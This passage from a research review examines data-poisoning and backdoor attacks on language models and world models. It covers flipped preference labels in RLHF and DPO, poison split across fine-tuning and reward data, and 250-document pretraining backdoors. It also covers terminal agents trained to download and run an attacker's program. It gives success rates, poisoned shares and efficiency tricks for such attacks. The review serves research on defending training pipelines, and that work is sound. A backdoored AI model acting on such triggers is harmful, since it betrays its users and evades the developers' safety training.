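Other attacks on world models use model poisoning instead. In *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026), the attacker releases a corrupted model to a victim who then trains or plans with clean data. In the strongest settings, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen action at every step, and the effect ended when the trigger disappeared. *TrojanWorld* (2026) also builds the backdoor into the world model and tests whether the behaviour can outlast the trigger. These attacks provide little evidence about how much false data an attacker would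 need, because the victim never trains on any.

### Simulators, hand-made triggers and the missing minimum

A simulator can make a trigger look the same every time, but Guo and colleagues note that changes in lighting, viewpoint and background make visible objects unreliable as triggers in real settings. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although their simulated and real tasks also differed. For the model they used on the real arm, the attacker's task succeeded in 80.3% of simulated trials and 57.5% of real ones. Simulation also can't show whether an attacker could get false episodes into a dataset, or whether a person checking the dataset would notice them.

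Hand-made triggers can make an attack look weaker than it could be. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated settings, the attack succeeded in 20.4% of trials with an unoptimised trigger object. Optimising the object's texture, size and position raised this to 86.4%, with the same share of false demonstrations and the same training method. The failure of a hand-made trigger at 1% contamination is therefore poor evidence that 1% is safe.

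None of these attacks computes a minimal teaching set. Most fix the amount of poison in advance and measure the damage, so their figures are upper bounds on how much poison an attacker needs in that setting. Bühler and Schutera show that three false episodes were enough to disable their robot, but they don't show that no two episodes could have done it.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the optimal attack as the smallest change to the rewards that gives the target policy a chosen margin over every other policy. Brown and Niekum's algorithm could approximate the smallest set of false demonstrations if the attacker supplied all the demonstrations and some reward function made the target policy optimal. If the dataset contained honest demonstrations, the attacker would also have to outweigh them, as on the grid. A neural network trained by behaviour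 cloning has no half-spaces to cover, and proving that an attack is the smallest possible would require ruling out every smaller set of false demonstrations.

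## Experiments: poisoned human feedback in language models

Real language models and attackers do not fit the assumptions behind the proofs of Nika and colleagues, so researchers have run experiments to measure how much false feedback it takes to change a model. In most of the attacks they tested, the attacker simply flips labels on existing preference pairs and, to plant a backdoor, also adds a trigger to the prompts.

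### Attacks from 2023 and 2024

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a malicious annotator who wants a secret trigger to unlock harmful answers on any subject. The annotator writes prompts containing the trigger and always marks the more harmful of two responses as preferred. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr altered randomly chosen pairs in a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using PPO for the reinforcement learning.

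Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 pairs, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on triggered test pairs from 73% to 42.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall. Yet the language model trained against this reward model stayed safe, and the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. At 0.5%, the reward model favoured the harmful response in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which is not far from chance. At 5%, it did so in 72% of pairs, and by wider margins.

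Poisoning 3% of the data was enough to create a backdoor if PPO made two passes through the data instead of one, although the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one harmful subject, but then the trigger had little effect on other subjects. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had shared the comparisons equally, each would have supplied 2.5% of them. One contractor could then have poisoned 0.5% of the data, but poisoning 5% would have required every comparison from two contractors.

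In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker sees the whole dataset and chooses which labels to flip, but cannot change the prompts. The goal is to make the model write longer answers, which cost more because providers charge by the token, without making it noticeably less safe. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels used to train a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They compared random flips among pairs whose preferred response was shorter with flips chosen for a large difference in length and a small difference in safety.

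| | Average length (tokens) | Longer than clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| Chosen flips | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |

The chosen flips therefore had more effect and were harder to notice. When Wang and colleagues dropped the safety condition, the average length rose to 116 tokens, but 16.7% of answers were harmful.

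An attacker who injects data controls the text as well as the label. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-Venom* that injecting preference pairs equal to 1–5% of the original dataset was enough to make a model mention a chosen entity in a favourable or unfavourable light. They note that developers often use the same preference data for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward model, so one injected pair can affect both stages.

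According to *SAFER* (2025), the attacks in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) needed to flip only 0.3% of labels, selected using gradients or distances between examples. This is the smallest share reported in this period. The attacks targeted reward models, and Rando and Tramèr's results show that a compromised reward model does not always produce a compromised language model.

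### Twenty-two models and eight triggers

These studies are hard to compare because their models, datasets and goals differ so much. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested the same attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. One attack altered 3% of the pairs so that the preferred response mentioned a particular brand, politician or political issue when the trigger was present. The other flipped 5% of the labels to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions when the trigger was present.

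In the first attack, the rate at which models mentioned the target rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model, when averaged over four targets. Model size did not predict the increase. In the Qwen-2.5 family, it was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger of two models was more resistant. The increase could also vary by target within a single model. For Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it was 47 points for one target and less than 1 for another.

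The trigger mattered as much as the model. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, keeping the target and the share of poisoned data the same. The increase ranged from 5 to 97 points, and the trigger used in the main benchmark gave only 5.6. A low score in the main results may therefore reflect a weak trigger rather than a robust model. Triggers that fitted badly with the surrounding text tended to work best, though a person reading the data would presumably notice them more easily.

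Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%, and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rises in a straight line with the share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, but their own formula suggests otherwise. For one target in Llama-3, it is

log(frequency) = 143.37 × share − 7.41,

with the share written as a fraction. This gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.12% at a share of 0.5%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. On this curve, small amounts do very little and the damage comes late. The curve also can't hold for larger shares, because it soon exceeds 100%.

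A backdoor can respond to more than the triggers in the training data. In another experiment, clean prompts stated one of two years, and poisoned prompts stated one of the two years that followed. Llama-3's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for the poisoned years. It was also low, at 28 and 32, for the next two years, which did not appear in training. Removing the exact triggers from users' prompts would therefore not have disabled this backdoor.

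### Choosing which labels to flip

Fu and colleagues' results suggest that 0.5% poison does little, but Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that 0.5% can be enough against DPO. Their attacker first trains the victim's model on clean data, then picks the pairs in which that model agrees most strongly with the honest label, adds a trigger to those prompts and flips the labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this attack on Anthropic's harmlessness data with three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma).

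They had GPT-4 rate how harmful Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned pairs | After two passes | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4%, selected | 4.18 | 4.24 |

After five passes through the data, 0.5% selected poison did as much harm as 4% random poison, but after two passes the same 0.5% had almost no effect. On Mistral, 0.5% selected poison had only about half the effect of 4% random poison, while 1% selected poison had more. The 0.5% figure therefore depends on the model and on long training, as well as on selection.

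The linear theory suggests why selecting which pairs to poison helps the attacker. In a log-linear policy, the clean model is most confident about pairs whose feature differences point furthest in the direction learned from clean data. Flipping the label on such a pair pushes the policy furthest in the opposite direction. For poisoning 0.5% of pairs by selection to match poisoning 4% at random, each selected pair would need about eight times the effect of a random one.

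To select these pairs, however, the attacker must know which model the developer will train. Llama 2's most influential pairs had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, so an attacker could perhaps use one as a stand-in for the other.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Flipping a selected 25% of the labels did about as much damage as flipping 50% at random, which leaves the labels with no information about which response is better. The need for more data without a trigger agrees with the linear proofs, in which honest data do not counteract a trigger that never appears in them.

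| Study | Models and training | Attacker's access | Poisoned share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7B and 13B, PPO | Writes prompts and labels responses | 5% | Trigger unlocks harmful answers |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, PPO | Sees all data, flips labels | 5% | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | RLHF on two public datasets | Injects pairs | 1–5% | Model mentions chosen entity in chosen tone |
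| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B, DPO | Edits prompts and responses | 3% | Mentions of target rise by 0.7 to 82 points |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Three 7B models, DPO | Knows the model, adds triggers, flips selected labels | 0.5–1% | Trigger makes answers more harmful |

### Poison in two stages

Most of these experiments poisoned only preference data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker also poisons the earlier supervised fine-tuning. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B.

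The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The attacker added a trigger to some of those 4,500 prompts and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) produced an attack success rate above 90% before preference training. The model still refused when the trigger was absent.

Preference training on clean data then seemed to remove the backdoor. The attack success rate was close to zero for every model after clean DPO or clean PPO. For the smallest Qwen model, it was zero after clean DPO even when the attacker had poisoned 4% of the refusal examples.

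The outcome changed when the attacker also flipped labels in the preference data, using the same trigger. The table shows attack success rates for the smallest Qwen model after DPO.

| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned DPO pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare the second and fourth rows as two attacks that each poison a total of 1.5% of the data. But the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a percent of 4,500 refusal examples is about 22 examples, or 0.09% of the whole fine-tuning set. If DPO used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in Anthropic's harmlessness data, the split attack needed about 450 false examples and the DPO-only attack about 640, so the split attack is even more efficient than the percentages suggest.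 However, the attacker has to supply harmful text for the fine-tuning examples, whereas poisoning the DPO data only requires adding triggers and flipping labels.

With PPO, the two kinds of poison depended on each other. Flipping 5% of the reward model's training labels had almost no effect on its own, and fine-tuning poison on its own did not survive clean PPO. Together they produced a working backdoor in the three larger models. The smallest Qwen model resisted the combination, even with 10% of the reward labels flipped. (The paper's grid of success rates names this resistant model in its caption, so the clearest evidence that both poisons are necessary is a separate grid for Llama-3. There, the trigger made answers more harmful only when both datasets contained poison.)

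### Why testing one stage at a time misleads

Suppose one team poisons only the fine-tuning data, runs clean PPO and finds no backdoor. Another team starts with a clean fine-tuned model, poisons only the reward data and also finds none. Each could conclude that several percent of poison in its dataset is harmless, yet using the two poisoned datasets together would produce a backdoor.

The closed-form policy for RLHF shows how this can happen. Reward training multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(reward gap/β), so its effect depends on the odds at the start. Suppose the fine-tuning poison makes the odds of a harmful answer to a triggered prompt 9 to 1, while clean fine-tuning makes them 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that a clean reward model divides these odds by 1,000 and a poisoned one multiplies them by 1,000. The probabilities of a harmful answer are then:

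| | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Almost 0 | 1% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 0.9% | 99.99% |

Sanderson and colleagues used a penalty strength of β = 0.3 for PPO, at which a factor of 1,000 requires a reward gap of only about 2.1.

The formula also leaves out that PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model produces one during training. If 5% of 42,500 prompts contain the trigger and each prompt is answered once, a model with odds of 1 to 100,000 of answering a triggered prompt harmfully would be expected to produce 0.02 harmful answers. The poisoned reward model would probably never reward one. A model with the fine-tuning backdoor would produce about 1,900.

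This may partly explain why poisoning the reward model at a 5% rate failed here but succeeded in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, although they state that their attack also works without them. Sanderson and colleagues' models were also trained on thousands of explicit refusals, which should make harmful answers rarer at the start.

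Sanderson and colleagues interpret their results as showing that clean preference training deactivates a fine-tuning backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments don't establish this, because the backdoor reappeared only when the preference data had been poisoned from the start, with no clean stage in between. A three-stage experiment on Llama-3 is a better test. After poisoned fine-tuning and clean DPO, PPO with a poisoned reward model failed to restore the backdoor, although a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through poisoned PPO.

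When the two datasets contained different triggers, each trigger mainly had its own effect, and the later-stage trigger dominated when both appeared in a prompt. Under DPO, the later-stage trigger lowered the average safety score from 1.14 to −5.23, while the earlier one lowered it only to 0.44. Under PPO, the earlier trigger had no measurable effect and the later one had very little. The experiments therefore don't show that unrelated attackers strengthen one another, and the strong combined attack requires either one attacker with access to both datasets or several who agree on a trigger.

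### Preferences that do not reach the answers

Poisoning DPO data can also fail when the poisoned share is much larger than 1%. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, mainly study poisoned datasets that attract developers because they raise benchmark scores, but they also used DPO to train two models on preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The trigger was a subject rather than a phrase, and the target policy was to volunteer a negative opinion about it.

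On new prompts, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia (2.8 billion parameters) and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Yet both models had learned the false preferences almost perfectly. After DPO, the share of poisoned training pairs in which the model gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen2.5.

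Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's objective explains this, because it rewards a model for ranking the preferred response above the rejected one, not for making the preferred response likely. Suppose the attacker's preferred response starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rejected one with 1 in 100. If training lowers these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100,000, the preferred response goes from ten times less likely than the rejected one to fifty times more likely. This is a large improvement under DPO's objective, even though the model now produces the attacker's response half as often.

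That would also help explain why DPO poison worked so much better for Sanderson and colleagues. A model mostly either refuses or complies with a harmful request, so making refusals less likely leaves compliance as the main alternative. But a model can discuss a subject neutrally in many ways, and ruling out one of them need not make the model negative. The experiments also differed in their models, triggers and training settings, however, and Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their results also fall within the range that Fu and colleagues found across models at a share of 3%.

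Developers therefore have to look at what a model writes to tell whether an attack has succeeded, because the loss on preference data and the share of pairs the model ranks correctly are poor measures of this.

### Users who vote

An attacker doesn't have to be hired as an annotator if a developer trains on feedback from chatbot users. Rando and Tramèr warn that preference data may become even harder to check if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted users. In experiments by Hilel and colleagues in 2025, ordinary users steered a model through their votes.

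A user who votes has much the same powers as Rando and Tramèr's annotator. The user writes the prompt, including any trigger, and judges the responses, which the model writes. Limiting each user's contribution would help, but the limit has to be strict. InstructGPT's limit of 200 prompts per user would let one user supply 0.6% of a set of 33,000 comparisons, which is more than the share of poisoned data that reversed the reward model's average preference in Rando and Tramèr's tests. Someone with several accounts could exceed the limit.

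Some newer training methods do not use votes. Sanderson and colleagues exclude group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores answers with fixed rules, because it has no preference labels to poison. Fixed rules suit tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, better than matters of taste or judgement.

### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

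Nika and colleagues' bounds suggest that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as the target policy moves away from the reference policy. Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO and PPO about equally vulnerable when they used random pairs for both. They also found that 0.5% poison was enough for DPO, while PPO needed at least 4%. That difference seems to contradict the bounds, but it compares selected pairs for DPO with random pairs for PPO.

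Sanderson and colleagues also used random pairs for both methods. Poisoning only the DPO data gave a success rate of 92.8% with 1.5% of the data poisoned, while poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect, even at 5%. But they set β to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, which ties the PPO model more closely to its reference policy. In the closed-form policy, a reward gap that multiplies the odds of an answer by 1,000 at β = 0.3 multiplies them by a billion at β = 0.1. Pathmanathan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that DPO is easier to poison when β is smaller. Their comparison of DPO and PPO used 0.1 for both, so it is the fairer test, although it covers only one model size and one poisoning rate, 10%.

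The experiments disagree with the proofs partly because Nika and colleagues count the pairs that an optimal attacker needs, whereas the experiments test whatever poison the researchers thought of. Pathmanathan and colleagues designed their selection rule for DPO, and nobody has found the best poison for PPO. Rando and Tramèr tried choosing the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness. With 3% of the data poisoned, this lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs to 29%, compared with 38% for random pairs, but at 0.5% random pairs did more damage. The flips that Wang and colleagues chose were clearly more effective against PPO than random ones. PPO may therefore seem to resist selected poison only because attackers have selected the wrong pairs.

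The results do not fit the theorem's prediction about distance from the reference policy. In Nika and colleagues' model, DPO's advantage comes from the distance between the reference policy and the attacker's target. Fine-tuning poison shortens that distance, so it should help attacks on DPO more than attacks on RLHF. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, it helped attacks on PPO more. Those attacks failed without it and succeeded with it, while attacks on DPO already worked and needed roughly half as much DPO poison for complete success. A more likely explanation than distance is that under PPO the model must generate the attacker's response before it can learn from it, whereas DPO trains directly on responses already in the data.

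Rando and Tramèr suggest instead that RLHF resists poison because it already has to cope with annotators who often disagree. Their own measurements make this doubtful, since the reward model, which is the part that learns from annotators, was corrupted by 0.5% poison. The resistance appeared later, during reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and colleagues likewise suspect that having two stages of learning protects PPO. This protection seems to come partly from unfinished training, because 3% poison worked after a second pass of PPO.

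The evidence therefore doesn't support choosing DPO for its resistance to poisoning, and it gives only weak grounds for choosing PPO. To determine which is more resistant, researchers would need to train models with both methods from the same fine-tuned model, using the same β, and attack each method with poison optimised for it.

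## Experiments: backdoors in training text, and whether their number or their share matters

Most of the experiments on human feedback measure poison as a share of the dataset. In pretraining, when a language model first learns from web text, even a small share is a lot of text. A model with 13 billion parameters may train on 260 billion tokens, so an attacker who needed 0.1% of them would have to plant 260 million. If the attacker needed only a fixed number of documents, larger datasets would make the attack easier, because they offer more places to plant the same documents.

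### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of every size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient use of compute. Separate runs at the two smaller sizes used half and double that amount. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each of these eight datasets, and ran every combination three times.

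The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger, which is easy to measure straight after pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions. The measure was the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 corresponds to visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

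The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw over 20 times more clean data. Since 100 documents were too few for the smallest model, the largest would need more than 2,000 if the required share were fixed, yet 250 were enough. This rules out a fixed share for this backdoor, but it doesn't show that the required number is exactly constant, because the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 and could change within that range as models grow.

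Model size and dataset size mostly grew together, so larger models might need a larger share of poison but also learn more from each document, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects, because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack worked about equally well in these runs, but they cover only the two smaller sizes.

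### Batches and later clean training

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved point halfway through. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

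A model trains on batches of examples and updates its weights once per batch. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of the batches that contained them (up to 50%). Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Fifty poisoned examples contribute to only one update if they are all in the same batch, but to fifty updates if each is in a different batch. If this is right, an attacker whose documents are scattered through a web crawl gets the more efficient arrangement automatically.

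The backdoor weakened slowly when training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. Its success rate started near 100% in every case, but the speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been arranged. Souly and colleagues compared only three arrangements and drew no general rule from them.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. Fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, reduced the backdoor almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that had been poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples were enough to cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. As few as 250 poisoned documents can therefore implant a backdoor, but this doesn't show that the backdoor would still work in a finished product.

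### Counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The share of poisoned data needed therefore fell from several percent in the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% in the largest.

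Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to these results. The formulas predict that a hundredfold larger dataset requires about three more poisoned examples for Llama and five more for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The exact formulas deserve little weight. The one for GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, well below the observed 50 to 90, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data.

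The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the training procedure. Raising the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The number also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make Qwen3-4B, a small open model, issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near this threshold, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the random seed.

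The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), poison sets of the same size, drawn from the same pool, gave success rates from 3% to 80% across three backdoor settings for LLaMA-3-8B. Experiments that choose poison at random can therefore overestimate how many examples a careful attacker needs.

### Why honest data barely pushes back

In the linear proofs, the product-promotion example required about 2.6 more false pairs for every additional honest pair. These results differ because the trigger never occurs in honest data. Suppose the reward model has a second feature that measures how promotional a response is when the prompt contains the trigger, and is zero otherwise. If the two responses in each false pair differ only in this feature, 15 false pairs give it a weight of 2 (with λ = 1), however many honest pairs the dataset contains.

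In practice, false pairs would differ in more than the second feature. A promotional response to a triggered prompt is also promotional in the ordinary sense, and honest data has taught the model to avoid promotional responses. The attacker therefore has to outweigh that training, even though nothing directly opposes what the false pairs teach about triggered prompts.

Suppose that in each of n honest pairs, the preferred response is less promotional than the other by 0.5. The attacker copies m of these pairs, adds the trigger to the prompts and flips the labels. Let w₁ be the weight on promotion and w₂ the extra weight on promotion when the trigger is present. The backdoor works once w₁ + w₂ is positive.

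At the tipping point, w₁ + w₂ = 0, and the model gives each false pair a probability of one half. Each false pair then pushes both weights up by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For w₂, this push must balance the penalty, so w₂ = m/4 and w₁ = −m/4. For w₁, the honest pairs push down while the false pairs and the penalty push up:

0.5n/(1 + exp(m/8)) = m/4 + m/4, or n = m(1 + exp(m/8)).

Without a trigger, the false pairs would have to outnumber the honest ones.

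| Honest pairs | False pairs needed without a trigger | False pairs needed with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 100,001 | 60 |

Each tenfold increase in honest data raises the number of false pairs needed by only about 15. The growth is slow because once a model ranks the honest pairs confidently, it learns little from more of them. An increase this small would be hard to see in pretraining runs that tried only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the linear theory is compatible with the number needed being nearly constant.

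This argument assumes that the learner sums its losses. If it averages them, the penalty in effect grows with the dataset. With averaging and λ = 0.001, giving the trigger feature a weight of 2 requires poisoning at least 1.4% of the data, even when no honest example counteracts it. This amounts to 15 examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 1,437 in a dataset of 100,000.

Pretraining partly fits both cases. Each poisoned document contributes to an update however large the dataset is, which suggests that a fixed number of them could be enough. But many training procedures shrink the weights slightly at every step, so a longer run has more steps in which to erase the poisoned documents' effect.

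### One example, if it is large enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm, its settings, the size of the dataset and a limit R on the length of honest examples, but none of the examples themselves. For a linear classifier, the learner minimises

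½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x),

where f is the weight vector and C sets the importance of the data relative to the penalty. The attacker picks a random direction and places one example of length r along it. With high probability, the backdoor works if

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where τ limits how closely any honest example lines up with the chosen direction.

If honest data does not use that direction at all, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not depend on n. Otherwise, one example is still enough, but its required length grows with the dataset. For R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, it must be about 100 times as long as the longest honest example when n is 1,000, and 10,000 times as long when n is 100,000. If the learner averages its losses, C shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the required length grows with √n even when honest data does not use the direction.

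These guarantees are worst cases. In experiments on seven datasets of images, emails and other measurements, one example was always enough, and on three of them it was no longer than the longest clean example. Peinemann and colleagues also extend the proof to neural networks, if the layers are wide and training moves the weights only a limited distance. They do not study whether anyone would notice the example. An attacker on a language model also couldn't copy the method directly, because a document can't be made a hundred times "longer" in an arbitrary direction.

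The results for one example and for 15 examples are consistent. A single example can give a trigger feature only a small weight (at most about 0.53 in logistic regression with λ = 1), but the attacker can compensate by using a very strong trigger once the model is in use.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, consider an attacker who can't do this, for instance because the trigger has to be a small sticker on a road sign, but who can choose any trigger strength for the training data. They prove for a class of linear models that attack success first rises with the training trigger's strength and then falls.

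Logistic regression with a fixed penalty of λ = 1 shows why. Suppose the attacker supplies 15 identical examples that contain only the trigger, at strength z. The learned weight w satisfies 15z/(1 + exp(zw)) = w.

| Trigger strength in training | Learned weight | Effect of a trigger of strength 1 | Effect of a trigger as strong as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 0.63 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 1.29 |
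| 5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 6.8 |

A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to classify with a small weight, so the model never learns a large one. This hurts the attacker only if the trigger must be weaker in use than it was in training. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, in tests on photographs with 5% of the data poisoned. They also find that the most effective trigger lies in the direction in which honest data varies least, which agrees with the one-poison theorem. Their learner averages its losses, so their formulas depend on the share of the data that is poisoned.

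In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) set out to explain the results of Souly and colleagues with a model that can learn new features. They find that in a linear model, the required trigger strength is proportional to the share of poison raised to the power −1/2. In a simple model that has learned to detect the trigger, the exponent is −1/4. If the share falls by a factor of 22, as it did between the smallest and largest pretrained models, the trigger must be 4.7 times as strong in the linear model and 2.2 times as strong in the other. The weaker dependence makes the pretraining result less surprising but does not fully explain it, because the trigger in those experiments stayed the same.

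### Terminal agents that run an attacker's command

Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and measured it before any further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. The researchers, from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then turned the models into terminal agents, which carry out requests by typing commands on a computer. This took three more training stages, all with clean data: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

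Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. In some runs it demonstrated the behaviour in imitation conversations, and in others it stated the rule in ordinary prose such as technical notes. The prose worked far better. For the largest model and the best trigger, the final success rate was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires.

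They also compared a rare string, which the attacker must place where the agent will encounter it, with a type of file path that can occur naturally on the victim's machine. The table shows results for prose after all training stages, averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | File path: at least one success in 32 samples | File path: success per sample | Rare string: at least one success in 32 samples | Rare string: success per sample |
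|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, it did so about half the time. Hu and colleagues defend the 32-sample measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. However, repeated attempts help more on some prompts than on others. If the rare string worked 1.8% of the time on every prompt, 32 attempts would succeed on 44% of prompts. The observed share was 10.5%, so a minority of prompts account for most of the successes.

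Hu and colleagues tested the file-path and rare-string triggers on different kinds of requests, which may explain part of the difference in results. They tested the file paths in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a natural step. For the rare string, they used other tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. Their tests without a trigger also used general tasks rather than setup requests with unrelated paths, so the near-zero rates in those tests do not show how specific the backdoor is to its file paths.

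The main runs cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters, because every model saw the same amount of text and the same amount of poison. Larger models were more vulnerable to the poison. It amounted to roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, the attack's final success rate was zero in all five runs, which covered every model size.

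Intermediate amounts gave erratic results. With the rare string, 50,000 documents produced a success rate of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on a dataset suited to its size. With 2,500 documents, the largest model reached 1.4%. These are single runs, and neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents explains the pattern. The study confirms that a pretraining backdoor can survive clean training, but it doesn't establish a reliable minimum amount of poisoned text. The results also don't show whether 250 documents failed because the behaviour was harder to learn or because the later training removed it.

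### Clean data that strengthens the poison

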